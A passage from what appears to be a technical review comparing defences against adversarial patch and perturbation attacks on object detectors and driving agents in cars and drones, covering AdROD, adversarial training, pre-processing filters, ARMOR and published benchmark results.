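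Each added member requires more computation but tends to improve robustness less than the one before. In tests with 2 to 30 members, Wu and colleagues found that attack success fell little further beyond ten, and clean accuracy dropped slightly as the ensemble grew. Some detectors need fewer members. With Faster R-CNN, two members cut the attack success rate of a printed stop-sign patch from 0.635 to 0.090, and adding a third or fourth did not lower it further.

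### How AdROD generates its members

A fixed ensemble gives an attacker time to study its members. AdROD avoids this by creating ten new detectors for every frame. A printed patch cannot change between frames, so it has to fool detectors that did not exist when the attacker designed the patch.

AdROD starts by drawing a list of random numbers, z, for each member. Small networks turn z into two narrow matrices, A and B, whose product changes the weights Θ of an ordinary detector:

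Θ′ = Θ + BA

This is a low-rank update, because A has r rows and B has r columns. For a layer with 256 × 512 = 131,072 weights, setting r = 4 means the two matrices contain only 4 × (256 + 512) = 3,072 values, which is why the generator fits in a vehicle's memory. Wu and colleagues found that r = 1 badly reduced accuracy and r = 64 made training unstable. Accuracy was highest at r = 32, but higher ranks made the ensemble less robust, so they chose 4.

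AdROD trains its generator only on clean images. The training loss combines the members' average detection error with a penalty for correlated weights. A stronger penalty lowered attack success up to a point, but also sharply reduced accuracy on clean images. AdROD therefore adds a second source of variety.

The same numbers z determine how the software scrambles each member's input. It divides the image into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and rearranges the 16 pixels in every block into one of about 21 trillion possible orders, using a different order for each colour channel. Large shapes survive because no pixel leaves its block, but the fine pattern of a patch breaks up. Each detector is trained to work with the scrambling that belongs to its own weights, as ATHENA pairs each classifier with a transformation.

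### Selecting boxes by disagreement

Accepting every box detected by any of ten such members would produce too many false boxes, so AdROD's continuous mode uses disagreement between members to decide which uncertain boxes to keep. A patch that fools only some members produces widely spread scores. Suppose four members give a patched sign objectness scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, with a variance of 0.125. They give a bush that looks a little like a sign 0.40, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.40, with a variance of 0.00125. The average scores are similar, but the variance for the sign is 100 times as large.

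The software keeps every box with a confidence of at least 0.5. It keeps a box with a confidence between 0.3 and 0.5 only if its position is among the ten in the frame with the most disagreement. The same disagreement could also be used to warn an operator.

Finally, the software adds the boxes that the ordinary detector finds in the unscrambled image. This restores real objects that the scrambling had hidden. If the ordinary detector and the ensemble report the same object with the same label, the software uses the ordinary detector's box, which is usually more precise. If the labels differ, the software uses the ensemble's box if that box has the higher confidence, and otherwise keeps both.

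### What each part contributes

Wu and colleagues tested the parts separately against a stop-sign patch that they added digitally to photographs. All the ensembles in the table accept any detection, except in the last row.

| Version | ASR | Clean mAP50 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary detector | 0.728 | 0.562 |
| One ordinary detector with scrambled input | 0.834 | 0.132 |
| Ensemble with neither kind of diversity | 0.705 | 0.562 |
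| Ensemble with varied weights only | 0.613 | 0.544 |
| Ensemble with scrambled input only | 0.498 | 0.476 |
| Ensemble with both | 0.195 | 0.424 |
| Ensemble with both, plus selection and merging | 0.195 | 0.541 |

If ten detectors each missed the sign in 72.8% of images independently, all ten would miss it in 4.2% of images. The ensemble with neither kind of diversity failed in 70.5%, so its members almost always failed on the same images. Varying only the weights made little difference.

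The two kinds of diversity lower the ASR more together than their separate effects suggest. If each reduced the ASR by the same proportion in combination as it did alone, the ASR would be about 0.43 instead of 0.195. The ordinary detector's poor results with scrambled input show that scrambling helps only when the detector has learned to handle it. Selection and merging then recovered most of the lost clean accuracy without raising the ASR.

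### Attacks designed for AdROD

In the adaptive tests, the attacker optimised a patch against the ordinary detector and a practice ensemble of two or ten generated detectors. The attacker's knowledge ranged from a collection of previously generated weights to the complete generator and the distribution of its random numbers, but never included the numbers drawn at run time.

| Attacker's knowledge beyond the ordinary detector | AdROD's ASR, 2 practice detectors | AdROD's ASR, 10 practice detectors | Undefended ASR, 2 practice detectors | Undefended ASR, 10 practice detectors |
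|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier weights | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.625 | 0.326 |
| Generator | 0.257 | 0.153 | 0.621 | 0.222 |
| Both | 0.245 | 0.169 | 0.628 | 0.234 |

The highest attack success rate against AdROD was 0.257, compared with 0.195 for a patch designed only for the ordinary detector. Wu and colleagues also tried an attack that made the practice detectors agree, so that disagreement would not reveal the hidden sign. It did worse at every setting they tested.

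These results probably underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve. Extra knowledge should never hurt an attacker, who can always ignore it. Yet patches optimised on ten practice detectors did worse against AdROD than patches made without any, and were much weaker against the undefended detector. The optimisation therefore failed to find the best available patch, and a better method or more computing time might find a stronger one. RobustDet collapsed after a change in the attack's step size, which shows how much such details can matter.

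The random numbers must also stay secret. An attacker who could predict them would know the detectors in advance, and could use a projector to show a different pattern for each frame. Wu and colleagues designed AdROD only for attacks on real objects, so rejecting fake ones could need a separate check that the object exists.

### An ensemble for a driving agent

Ensembles can also protect the part of the system that chooses how to drive. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated driver by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The driver receives 25 numbers describing the traffic and chooses whether to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on.

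The ensemble is three input filters in front of this single driver. One adds a little random noise. Another is an autoencoder, a small network trained to reproduce numbers recorded without an attack and meant to filter out the attacker's changes. The third uses principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the main patterns of variation. The software averages the three results, and the driver acts on the average. By this report's definitions, the method is pre-processing, and it doesn't require running several drivers.

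In the motorway scenario, the attack raised the collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. Each filter alone lowered it to about 0.25, and the average of all three lowered it to 0.09. The mean reward recovered from 5.87 to 18.38, still well below the 30.63 without an attack. In a simpler scenario with merging traffic, the collision rate rose from 0.01 to 0.69 under attack and fell to 0.02 with the ensemble.

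These tests used only the fast gradient sign method, which changes the input in a single step. The attack calculated that step for the driver without the filters, so it did not account for the defence. An adaptive attacker could include the filters in the calculation and take many steps, as He and colleagues did. Mohan and colleagues plan to test stronger attacks, including PGD. They give no results for the filters in normal traffic, so the filters' effect on everyday driving is unknown.

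## How do the three compare when tested on the same driving task?

Separate papers use different detectors, attacks and test images, so their scores cannot be ranked against one another. Two studies, however, ran several defences on the same driving tasks. One compares adversarial training with pre-processing, and the other, by AdROD's designers, also includes an ensemble.

### The distance to the car ahead

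*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software from Comma.ai. OpenPilot's network uses camera images to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. The researchers altered the part of each video frame that showed this vehicle and measured how much the estimate changed.

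Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, did the most damage. When the car ahead was within 20 m, it raised the estimated distance by 34.45 m on average, so a car 10 m ahead would seem to be about 44 m ahead. Random noise raised the estimate by only 0.30 m.

The table gives the average error in metres under Auto-PGD. A positive error means the vehicle seems farther away than in the clean frame, and a negative error means it seems closer.

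| Defence | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m | Added time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 | none |
| Adversarial training on a mix of attacks | 5.84 | 2.91 | 3.42 | 1.47 | none |
| Median blur | 25.57 | 6.65 | 1.37 | 2.20 | about 20 ms |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.87 | 7.89 | 0.75 | 0.94 | about 20 ms |
| Randomisation (resizing, padding or noise) | 5.04 | −0.20 | −11.56 | −21.25 | about 20 ms |
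| Purification with a diffusion model | 4.98 | −1.05 | −3.90 | −3.77 | 1 to 2 s |

Adversarial training, randomisation and purification all cut the error at close range to between 5 and 6 m, but their speeds differ greatly. At 50 km/h a car travels 0.3 m in 20 ms, but 14 to 28 m in the time the diffusion model, DiffPIR, needs to process one frame. Chen and colleagues call that delay unacceptable and note that DiffPIR was not designed for real-time use. They don't name the hardware used for any of these timings.

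With randomisation, the defence itself must cause most of the error, because the errors were almost the same under all four attacks, including the random noise that hardly affected the undefended network. They were about +5 m at close range, zero between 20 and 40 m, −11 m between 40 and 60 m, and −21 to −24 m beyond that. If the true distances lie in the middle of each band, a car 10 m away seems to be 15 m away and one 70 m away seems to be about 48 m away. Randomisation pulls every estimate towards roughly 30 m, which partly explains why it looks good at close range, where the attack pushes the estimate far too high. In traffic, it could make the car brake for vehicles that are still a long way off.

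Adversarial training produced the largest error in the study. With random noise added to the frame, the network trained on mixed attacks underestimated distances between 60 and 80 m by 43.04 m on average. The same network was wrong by less than 1.5 m at that range under the three stronger attacks, which is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the training improved close-range estimates at the expense of distant ones. The single 43.04 m value could come from a few bad frames or a mistake in the data, and the test needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

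All these figures are averages of signed errors. If the network overestimates by 20 m in one frame and underestimates by 20 m in the next, the average error is zero. A small average therefore doesn't show that the individual estimates were accurate, and a car that brakes based on them could still behave badly.

### Stop signs and the choice of training attack

For the second task, the team trained a YOLOv8 detector to find only stop signs. They then retrained copies of it, each on 416 images from a single attack, and tested each copy on the other attacks. The attacks were random noise, the one-step FGSM attack, Auto-PGD and RP2, a method for designing printable stickers for road signs. They also retrained one copy on 104 images from each attack. The table gives mAP50 scores, where higher is better.

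| Defence | Random noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.705 | 0.727 | 0.951 | 0.890 |
| Trained on random noise | – | 0.893 | 0.956 | 0.840 |
| Trained on FGSM | 0.945 | – | 0.951 | 0.878 |
| Trained on Auto-PGD | 0.989 | 0.856 | – | 0.856 |
| Trained on RP2 | 0.551 | 0.408 | 0.881 | – |
| Trained on all four | 0.906 | 0.886 | 0.879 | 0.820 |
| Median blur | 0.946 | 0.855 | 0.988 | 0.895 |
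| Bit-depth reduction | 0.702 | 0.740 | 0.938 | 0.890 |
| Randomisation | 0.830 | 0.756 | 0.934 | 0.874 |
| Purification with a diffusion model | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.995 | 0.937 |

The detector trained on RP2 stickers scored much worse against FGSM than the undefended detector, at 0.408 compared with 0.727. Training on the other attacks transferred better, but only to faint noise. RP2 is the only attack in the table designed for printing, and every adversarially trained copy that the team tested against it scored below the undefended detector. Mixed training scored lowest, at 0.820.

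Purification scored highest against every attack but took a second or more per frame. Median blur was much faster and came close to purification's score against random noise and Auto-PGD, but it hardly changed the score against RP2.

The Auto-PGD column of this table can't support any conclusion about strong attacks. Auto-PGD lowered the undefended detector's score only to 0.951, whereas random noise lowered it to 0.705. Chen and colleagues attribute the small drop to the simple task, since the detector had to recognise just one class, but random noise and FGSM lowered the same detector's score much more on the same task.

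More likely, the random noise may have been larger than the changes Auto-PGD was allowed to make, or Auto-PGD may have optimised the wrong thing. Its designers built it for classifiers, and raising a detector's total loss doesn't necessarily hide a sign. An attack that searches for the most harmful change within a limit should do at least as well as a random change within the same limit. When it does much worse, the attack needs fixing before anyone uses it to compare defences. Auto-PGD was the strongest of the four attacks on the distance task, so the problem seems to be how the team applied it to the stop-sign detector.

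### AdROD and its rivals

Wu and colleagues compared AdROD with adversarial training and five defences that process or mask the image, all on the same small YOLO detector. They trained one version of the detector against patches on stop signs and another against patches on people. The processing figures below include running the detector itself, and clean accuracy was measured on everyday photographs containing 80 kinds of object.

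| Defence | Time per image | Clean mAP50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1λ | 0.562 |
| Adversarial training, stop signs | 1λ | 0.539 |
| Adversarial training, people | 1λ | 0.539 |
| LGS | 1.1λ | 0.472 |
| SAC | 5.6λ | 0.558 |
| JPEG compression | 6.7λ | 0.537 |
| AdROD, ten detectors running continuously | 13.11λ | 0.541 |
| ObjectSeeker | 96.6λ | 0.557 |

With λ at 15 ms, as on the Jetson AGX Xavier, SAC would take 84 ms and ObjectSeeker 1.4 seconds. LGS adds almost no time but lowers clean accuracy by a sixth. The ensemble and adversarial training have almost the same clean accuracy, so the choice between them depends on time and how well they resist attacks.

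The team tested attacks by digitally adding patches to photographs and video frames, with one attacked object in each. An attack counted as successful if the detector missed the object, mislabelled it or drew its box in the wrong place. The table gives the attack success rate, so lower is better.

| Object and patch | None | JPEG | LGS | SAC | Jedi | ObjectSeeker | Adversarial training, stop signs | AdROD |
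|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP2 | 0.701 | 0.682 | 0.490 | 0.701 | 0.678 | 0.602 | 0.153 | 0.180 |
| Stop sign, FTE | 0.851 | 0.808 | 0.644 | 0.851 | 0.789 | 0.759 | 0.187 | 0.218 |
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 0.728 | 0.751 | 0.521 | 0.728 | 0.655 | 0.651 | 0.190 | 0.195 |
| Stop sign, smooth SysAdv | 0.375 | 0.360 | 0.414 | 0.375 | 0.483 | 0.287 | 0.093 | 0.153 |
| Person, rectangular | 0.685 | 0.674 | 0.563 | 0.635 | 0.587 | 0.524 | 0.676 | 0.172 |
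| Person, square | 0.587 | 0.567 | 0.298 | 0.124 | 0.332 | 0.336 | 0.646 | 0.088 |
| Traffic light, flush | 0.443 | 0.424 | 0.167 | 0.057 | 0.261 | 0.290 | 0.234 | 0.096 |
| Traffic light, wide | 0.729 | 0.765 | 0.351 | 0.131 | 0.547 | 0.512 | 0.483 | 0.202 |
| Car, fixed position | 0.913 | 0.895 | 0.648 | 0.644 | 0.882 | 0.913 | 0.614 | 0.247 |
| Car, free position | 0.868 | 0.881 | 0.667 | 0.534 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.504 | 0.288 |

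FTE is another published attack on stop signs, and SysAdv is the patch that Wang, Luo and colleagues designed around a car's braking distance.

On stop signs, adversarial training did slightly better than the AdROD ensemble against all four patches and took a thirteenth of the running time. With the SysAdv patch, the rates were 0.190 for adversarial training and 0.195 for AdROD. AdROD did much better on other objects. A patch at a fixed position on a car succeeded in 61.4% of frames against adversarial training and 24.7% against AdROD. Adversarial training on stop signs gave no useful protection when the object was a person, and it made people slightly easier to hide with the square patch.

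How well the pre-processing defences worked depended heavily on the type of patch. SAC did better than AdROD on traffic lights, but on stop signs its results were identical to the undefended detector's for all four patches, so it apparently removed nothing that mattered. Wu and colleagues explain that SAC's designers built it mainly for square, finely patterned patches. Smoothing the SysAdv patch made it less effective against the undefended detector, but LGS and Jedi then worsened detection, probably because they altered the real sign and left the patch in place.

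### Outdoors and on another team's vehicle

Wu and colleagues also printed the SysAdv patch, fixed it to a real stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 m away. Against the undefended detector, the patch had no effect from 20 to 12 m. It then succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m, in all frames between 8 and 4 m, and in 46% within 4 m. Against AdROD, the attack's average success rate was 2.5%. The detector trained on stop signs did about as well as AdROD, and the one trained on people did much worse.

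The test shows that the defences work against a printed patch, but the attack started late. Even the undefended detector could still pick up the sign at 15 m, where a car at 30 mph has to start braking.

In a harder test, a third party running a vehicle security challenge recorded the patch with its own wide-angle camera from a vehicle moving at 20 km/h, and the sign looked smaller in these frames. One version of the patch had a success rate of 0.759 against the undefended detector and 0.310 against AdROD. The other, optimised at a lower resolution, had rates of 0.719 and 0.219. AdROD still prevented more than half of the successful attacks, but its failure rate was around ten times as high as on the private road.

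These rates would fit samples of 29 and 32 frames, or about three seconds of video each at the camera's 10 frames a second. If the samples were that small, a single frame would change a rate by about 3 percentage points. The team reports no results for rival defences on this vehicle, so it is unclear which defence would have worked best with the new camera.

In another test, the attacker covered the whole stop sign with a semi-transparent pattern instead of a solid patch. AdROD did better than every rival, including the detector trained on stop signs, when the pattern was at most 30% opaque. More opaque patterns distorted the sign so much that all the detectors performed worse. The adversarially trained detector lost its small lead over the ensemble because its training had covered stop signs but not this kind of change.

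### Attacks that ignore the defence

The main tests in both studies reuse attacks designed for an undefended model. This can make a defence look stronger than it is, because an attack tuned to one network may fail against a slightly different one that is no more robust.

Chen and colleagues retrained the distance network on nothing but random noise, and its close-range error under Auto-PGD fell from 34.45 to 7.43 m, almost as low as the 5.84 m with mixed adversarial training. Random noise is a poor substitute for an optimised attack, so this training probably did not make the network resistant. More likely, retraining changed the weights enough that the stored attack images no longer worked as well. An attacker who ran Auto-PGD again on the retrained network might restore much of the error. The same doubt applies to the result for mixed training.

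In the AdROD study, only AdROD was tested against attacks designed to beat it, and the highest attack success rate against it rose from 0.195 to 0.257. The matching figure for adversarial training is unknown, so the near-tie on stop signs compares the two defences against a patch designed to beat neither. The lack of such tests for the other defences probably helps the filters' results most, because an attacker can often account for a fixed filter when computing the attack.

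A test on robot arms shows how much an attack can improve when it accounts for the defence. *DRIFT*, a 2026 paper on a patch attack (unrelated to the filter-based defence of the same name), reports that strong JPEG compression cut the attack success rate to 2%, but the rate rose to 28.7% when the attacker included the compression in the optimisation. That was still well below the rate without compression, so JPEG still gave some protection in this test.

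Reusing attacks is still common. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares a new sign classifier with nine defences, including JPEG and random smoothing but not adversarial training. It generates every attack against fixed models.

### A comparison with attacks made for each defence

In the PBCAT study, Li, Zhu and colleagues applied a stricter test by designing new attacks against each defence, assuming that the attacker knew everything about it. They tested pre-processing and adversarial training on the same task, which was detecting people with Faster R-CNN. AdvPatch is a printed patch, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover a person's clothes. The scores are mAP50, and a higher score means better detection.

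| Defence | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.962 | 0.373 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| LGS | 0.959 | 0.241 | 0.039 | 0.043 |
| SAC | 0.962 | 0.571 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Jedi | 0.923 | 0.644 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| NAPGuard | 0.961 | 0.470 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| Adversarial training on faint noise | 0.959 | 0.561 | 0.305 | 0.396 |
| PBCAT | 0.954 | 0.776 | 0.602 | 0.564 |

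Adversarial training clearly performed best here. Jedi and SAC gave real protection against the small patch, but no pre-processing method scored above 0.05 against patterned clothing. In the AdROD tests, by contrast, all five image-processing defences beat adversarial training on both patches worn by people, although JPEG only narrowly beat it on the rectangular one.

Much of this reversal probably comes from the training data. Wu and colleagues trained the detector in that table on attacked stop signs, then tested it on people. PBCAT trains on 80 kinds of attacked objects, including people. A car maker would be unlikely to train its detector on attacked stop signs alone, so the 0.614 on cars, which were left out of the training, is weak evidence of how well adversarial training would work if it included them.

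In the PBCAT tests, LGS did much worse than Jedi against an AdvPatch designed for each defence, and an independent benchmark supports this ranking. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 patch defences on 11 detectors, using 94 types of patch on images of people. With patches designed for the undefended detectors, LGS raised the average score from 0.31 to 0.72, while Jedi raised it to 0.59. When the attacker took the defence into account, a smoother patch could easily get past LGS, but a patch with low enough entropy to escape Jedi tended to lose its effect on the detector.

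Resistance to adaptive attacks can be misleading. In the benchmark, PAD, which finds patches with a large general-purpose segmentation network, lost little accuracy under these attacks. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of calculating useful gradients through that network. A better optimisation method might therefore reduce PAD's accuracy further. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image.

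### Who designed the winner

AdROD and PBCAT each won a comparison run by its own designers. That doesn't make either result wrong, but a team knows its own method best and can easily give it better settings than the others.

Wu and colleagues ran the rival defences in their original configurations, but they tuned several of AdROD's settings, including the size of the scrambled blocks and the rank of its weight updates, against SysAdv patches on stop signs. The main comparison includes the same attack, which gives AdROD some advantage. The results for people, traffic lights and cars are better evidence because the team describes no such tuning on them.

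Chen et al. and Zheng et al. had no defence of their own to promote, but neither team tested an ensemble. The most useful comparison is therefore still missing. It would test PBCAT and an ensemble such as AdROD on the same detector, with new patches optimised against each. One obstacle is the lack of adversarially trained backbones for YOLO, the family of detectors on which AdROD mainly runs.

### Slow methods and slow code

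The speed figures need as much care as the attack results. JPEG compression is a simple calculation, yet it is surprisingly slower than SAC, which runs a whole neural network (6.7λ against 5.6λ). Wu and colleagues attribute this to JPEG encoding running on the CPU, the computer's general-purpose processor, while the detector runs on the much faster GPU.

They chose λ as a unit that would not depend on the device. That works for ensembles, whose members speed up along with the detector, but not for a filter that runs on another processor. With a faster GPU and the same CPU, JPEG would take just as many seconds, so its time in λ would rise.

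*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* gives a much lower figure. JPEG raised the time per image from 5 to 8 ms, a factor of 1.6, on a desktop computer with an RTX 3090. The classifier, ResNet50, normally takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, and AdROD's images have about eight times as many pixels. If the added time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, the extra 3 ms becomes about 24 ms. If Wu and colleagues timed JPEG on the Jetson, it added about 85 ms there, and the slower processor could account for most of the remaining difference.

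The long processing time therefore seems to come from the image size and the processor, not from JPEG itself. Many embedded computers have a dedicated JPEG circuit that could shorten it. Even if it added no delay, JPEG would be a poor choice against printed patches, because SysAdv succeeded slightly more often with it than without it.

Timings of the same defence vary just as much elsewhere. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025), a paper on detecting patches with large vision-language models, gives 0.92 seconds per image for JPEG and 1.58 seconds for SAC. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, SAC was the fastest of nine defences at 44 ms, while LGS took 832 ms. Wu and colleagues found the opposite order: LGS added only a tenth of the detector's own running time, while SAC added more than four times that running time. LGS is a simple calculation that a GPU can run quickly, so the 832 ms result probably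 reflects the code. Wu and colleagues left Jedi out of their timings for a similar reason, because the only available version runs in MATLAB, a research programming environment that no car would use on the road.

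## What changes on a drone?

Most of the tests so far used images taken at ground level. A drone's camera records cars and people from above, often from so far away that they look small, and filters can erase small objects. Developers also often have too few labelled aerial images for adversarial training. A drone has to lift its own computer and battery, so the weight and power use of extra hardware matter more than they do in a car.

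### What extra models cost in flight time

Many research drones carry a small computer from Nvidia's Jetson range. Nvidia's power settings run from about 7 to 25 watts on the Orin Nano, 10 to 30 watts on the older AGX Xavier and 15 to 60 watts on the AGX Orin. A drone with usable battery energy E can hover for

T = E / (P_hover + P_computer)

An extra computer shortens a drone's flight because it draws power and adds weight. With the same rotors, the ideal hover power grows with the drone's mass to the power of 1.5.

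In AdROD's tests on the AGX Xavier, an ensemble of ten detectors processed 5.4 frames a second, so a camera running at 20 frames a second would need four boards sharing the work. Three detectors would take about 76 ms per frame, which two boards could handle. The table applies this to a hypothetical 4 kg drone with 200 watt-hours of usable energy. Each board draws 30 watts, and each one after the first adds 300 g, including its cooling.

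| Detectors | Boards | Computing power | Hover power | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 W | 400 W | 28 min |
| 3 | 2 | 60 W | 446 W | 24 min |
| 10 | 4 | 120 W | 542 W | 18 min |

The ten-detector ensemble shortens the flight by more than a third. Lifting the extra boards takes 142 watts and running them takes 90, so in this example their weight uses more power than their computing. Adversarial training doesn't change the flight time if the detector stays the same size.

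Pre-processing needs no extra detectors, but it can be slow on a small board. In *PatchBlock*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) timed a patch filter on two Jetson computers. The filter divides the image into small windows and measures how strongly the pixel values in each window depend on those in neighbouring windows. Adversarial patches tend to have unusual values on this measure, so the filter keeps only the main patterns in the most unusual windows, which weakens the patch. It runs on the CPU, leaving the GPU free for the detector.

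For an image of 416 × 416 pixels, PatchBlock took 0.78 seconds on the Jetson Orin and 1.38 seconds on the Orin Nano. Running it on the CPU leaves the GPU free but doesn't remove this delay. In the earlier example of a drone with 10 m of sensing range, a delay of 1.38 seconds would cut the top safe speed from 9.8 to 5.1 m/s. None of the test images were aerial. On one set of photographs, PatchBlock raised the detection score for people with patches from 14% to 93%, but these percentages are consistent with a sample of only 14 people.

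Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared energy use on a laptop. PatchBlock used 15.8 joules per batch of images and Jedi used 48.9. PatchBlock is the more efficient of the two filters, but laptop measurements can't establish how much either would shorten a drone's flight.

### Objects a few pixels wide

A drone hovering at 100 m with its camera pointing straight down and an 80° field of view captures a strip of ground 168 m wide. If the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels across, as many detectors require, each metre covers 3.8 pixels. A car is then about 17 pixels long, and a person half a metre across is 2 pixels wide.

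A 3 × 3 median filter would erase this person, because a 2 × 2 pixel object fills at most four of the nine pixels in any window. At 50 m the person covers about 4 × 4 pixels and loses only the corners, so a developer who tests the filter at low altitude could miss the problem.

A patch beside a landing pad grows in the image as the drone descends, so certified masks that cover it from 50 m may be far too small at 5 m.

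From high up, a patch covers too few pixels to show fine detail. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a study of a training method for aerial detectors, therefore used smooth patches that still work at low resolution. Smoothness also helped the patches get past filters. SHIELD, a defence based on JPEG compression, worked well against patches of random pixels but gave little protection against the smooth ones.

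A patch with no adversarial pattern can also hide small objects from a detector. Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, trained seven detectors to find vehicles in VisDrone, a public collection of drone images. A plain grey square covering 20% of each vehicle's box had an average attack success rate of 53%. An adversarial patch of the same size reached 84%, so the pattern added only 31 percentage points.

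These results exclude the smallest objects, because Pathak and colleagues removed anything that filled less than 0.1% of the image. In a 640 × 640 pixel image, the smallest remaining vehicles would measure about 20 × 20 pixels and their patches about 9 × 9. Smaller vehicles would probably be even easier to hide.

### Attacks on drone detectors and trackers

A car roof is a good place for a patch meant to fool a drone's detector, because few objects block the drone's view of it. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested printed patches of about 1.2 × 0.8 m on three parked cars, filmed from a drone at 60 m. The detector's average confidence fell by 25% for one car, 49% for another and 79% for the third, so the same method can work much better on one car than on another.

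Later attacks became stronger and harder to notice. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports that average precision fell by up to 88% when the attacker knew the detector and up to 85% when the attacker did not. These are the attacks' best results, but they suggest that keeping the detector secret may give little protection. In *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024), Kong, Liang and Ren matched the patch's colours to the ground around it. In digital tests, the detector's mAP with these patches was within 2 points of its mAP with conspicuous ones, so a person watching the video could easily overlook an effective patch.

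Drones that follow a moving target often use a Siamese tracker, a network that stores a picture of the target from the first frame and looks for the best match in a small search area of each new frame. *Ad2Attack* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2022) shrinks the image of the search area, then rebuilds it with a network that adds faint changes. These changes lower the target's score, raise the background's score and make the tracker's box drift. The attack sharply reduced the accuracy of seven trackers on three sets of drone videos.

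Small errors can build up in this kind of tracker, because each result determines where it searches next. A defence that produces a clean image a second late may be useless if the target has already left the search area.

In *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles*, Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2022) made a small drone crash in a laboratory test by attacking its video stream. The drone, a DJI Tello, followed a bottle around an office while linked by Wi-Fi to a desktop computer. The attacking program altered the images before they reached the detector and learned during the flight how to move the detector's bounding box. The drone crashed after ten minutes of this training. The attack needed access to the images, and the drone had no defence.

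Yoon and colleagues also simulated a drone tracking a car. Two versions of their attack, which produced each change in a single pass through a network, caused collisions in 74% and 76% of runs. An older method took about a second to optimise the change for each frame and caused no collisions, even though it could make larger changes. An attacker who alters live video must therefore also work quickly, whereas one who uses a printed patch can finish the calculation before the flight.

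### Restoring the hidden part of a vehicle

Pathak and colleagues designed a pre-processing defence for drones, meant to restore what a patch covers. They pasted pictures of ordinary textures onto vehicles in drone images and trained a network with only 1.2 million parameters to recover the original image. Training uses neither adversarial patches nor the detector, so an operator can replace the detector without retraining the defence.

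The network lowered the average attack success rate across the seven detectors from 84% to 59% and added about 4% to the processing time. A similar network that blacked out the patch did worse, probably because part of the vehicle stayed hidden. Even so, 59% is higher than the 53% success rate of plain grey squares without any defence.

The small delay is promising, but Pathak and colleagues don't name the hardware they used to measure it. They also give no detection scores for clean frames after processing, so the network's effect on normal flights is unknown. They did not test attacks designed to get around the defence, and their physical test used toy cars on a laboratory floor. They warn that patterns unlike the training textures will probably get through.

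*Segment and Recover* (2025) addresses changing viewpoints with a pre-processing method for patches that vary in size, position and orientation. The method needs no extra training. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2025) instead trains a detector to recognise patches as well as objects. This detector lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks on a tracking system in AirSim, a flight simulator, but a simulator cannot show how it would run on a real drone's computer.

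### ARMOR and the shortage of aerial images

Drone footage is plentiful, but little of it is labelled. Lighting, altitude and camera angle vary from site to site, so developers have to label new images by hand and may end up with only a few hundred. Adversarial training was unstable and performed badly in every setting when Wang, Lau and colleagues tried it on their small aerial dataset.

ARMOR replaces optimised attacks with random patches and uses the box labels that a detector needs anyway. It trains the detector in three phases:

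1. The developer trains an existing detector on images from the site, with simulated weather such as rain and fog.
2. The software blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and puts a patch of random pixels in the middle of each car. The detector then has to recognise cars from their own features, even when something covers part of the roof.
3. The software adds images with their normal backgrounds to the training set. Without this phase, the detector tends to report any visible region as a car.

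Like adversarial training, ARMOR adds no work during the flight. It isn't adversarial training in the strict sense, because its patches aren't optimised to mislead the detector.

ARMOR's main test used 843 images of a side street, 780 for training and 63 for testing. Du and colleagues had taken them from the tenth floor of a building, 40 m above the ground. The table gives the average confidence for real cars, and detectors usually report a car only if their confidence is at least 0.5. A transferred patch was made to fool the original detector, and a defence-aware patch was made to fool the newly trained one.

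| Training | Clean | Transferred patch | Defence-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site images with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| The same, with random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| The same, with a black-background phase | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Full ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Blacking out the background helped most against defence-aware patches but caused many false detections. Average precision on clean images fell to 0.64, and the third phase brought it back to 1.00.

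The rival defences scored between 0.14 and 0.30 against defence-aware patches. They included SHIELD, the patch finder PAD and randomized smoothing, which combines predictions from many noisy copies of the image. For these three, the attack targeted only the detector behind the defence, so their scores may be too high.

Confidence scores may overstate the practical gap between ARMOR and ordinary training. With a defence-aware patch, the ordinarily trained detector gave cars an average confidence of only 0.14, but its average precision was 0.95, so it still ranked the cars above almost everything else in the images. A lower detection threshold might have recovered most of them, although it could add false detections in busier scenes.

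Wang, Lau and colleagues also varied the defence-aware attack in five ways. The strongest version started from random pixels instead of an existing patch and reduced ARMOR's average confidence from 0.62 to 0.48. At that level, a detector with the usual threshold would probably miss about half the cars. They did not test these variations against the rival defences.

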